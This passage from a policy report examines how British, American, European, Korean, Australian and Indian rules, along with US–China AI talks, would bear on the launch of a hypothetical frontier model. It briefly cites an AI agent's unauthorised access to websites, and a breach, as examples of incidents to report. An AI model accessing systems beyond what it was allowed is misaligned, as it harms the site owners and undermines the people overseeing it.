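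Data protection and other general laws would still apply to the invented model in Britain, but none of them would require the company to show it to AISI before launch. Ministers can argue that AISI has seen more models through voluntary cooperation than many regulators have through legal powers, and that compulsion might make companies less open with its staff. This is a better argument for keeping the cooperation informal than for having no legal power to fall back on. A narrow law could require a developer to share a model only if it had refused to do so voluntarily.

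### How one country's rules affect others

Suppose that on 18 December the US Commerce Department sends the company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. A bank in London and a hospital in Seoul could lose access to the model that evening, although no British or Korean official had objected to it. They might also wait longer than American customers to regain access, as foreign users of Mythos 5 did in June.

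The US government can also affect foreign testing, as it did in September when it asked developers to delay AISI's access. If it repeated that request for the invented model and used the full 30 days, AISI would get access on 1 December, two weeks before the public launch.

European rules affect other countries mainly through the documents they require from companies. A developer that has prepared a framework and a Model Report for the AI Office has already done much of the work California requires. The full reports could also help other regulators, but they are confidential under the AI Act, and the Commission can share them with a regulator outside the EU only under an agreement that protects their confidentiality. Without such an agreement, Australia or South Korea would learn mostly from what the Commission or the developer chose to publish.

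Complying with different national rules also costs money. Costa cited research finding that European companies spend about 40% of their technology budgets on compliance, and he recommended basing national rules on international standards so that companies could reuse their compliance work. His employer would benefit from this because it sells cloud services in many countries. The 40% figure covers businesses in general, while the frontier rules affect a few large companies and overlap a good deal.

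### Countries that depend on American models

South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argued in September that slowing down is "an entirely different matter" for a country that is already ahead. In The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026), he warned that countries without frontier models could fall behind in technology, industry and national security. He still wanted safety work to keep pace. Article 32 may make that easier to accept, because Korean developers probably have no models above 10²⁶ FLOP yet and the duty falls mainly on foreign developers.

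Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", as Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports. He wants to regulate the companies and attract more AI development to Australia. But an Australian regulator can only set conditions for selling a model in Australia; it cannot make the US government allow the sale. If the conditions are expensive to meet, a developer might release the model in Australia last because the market is fairly small.

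Reddy, writing from India, sees the American review as part of a shift from protecting the public from AI to using AI to strengthen the nation. He thinks this leaves other countries unsure who will get access to frontier models. A government that wants more certainty could fund its own model or keep copies of an open one, which neither Washington nor Beijing could switch off. The open model would be some months behind the best closed ones.

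### Summits and the US–China dialogue

International agreements would have little direct effect on the launch, because the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris gave officials no power over releases. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At Seoul, the companies made promises about risk thresholds. By the Paris summit in February 2025, governments had moved towards promoting AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

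The talks between the United States and China may matter more because the two countries have most of the leading developers. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

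On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. In the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government announced a shared test or a level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back.

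The incident channel also needs rules inside each country. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents and then agree which ones to pass on. He thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would give earlier warning, but each report would also give a rival information about a developer's models and security, so both governments have a reason to prefer a high one.
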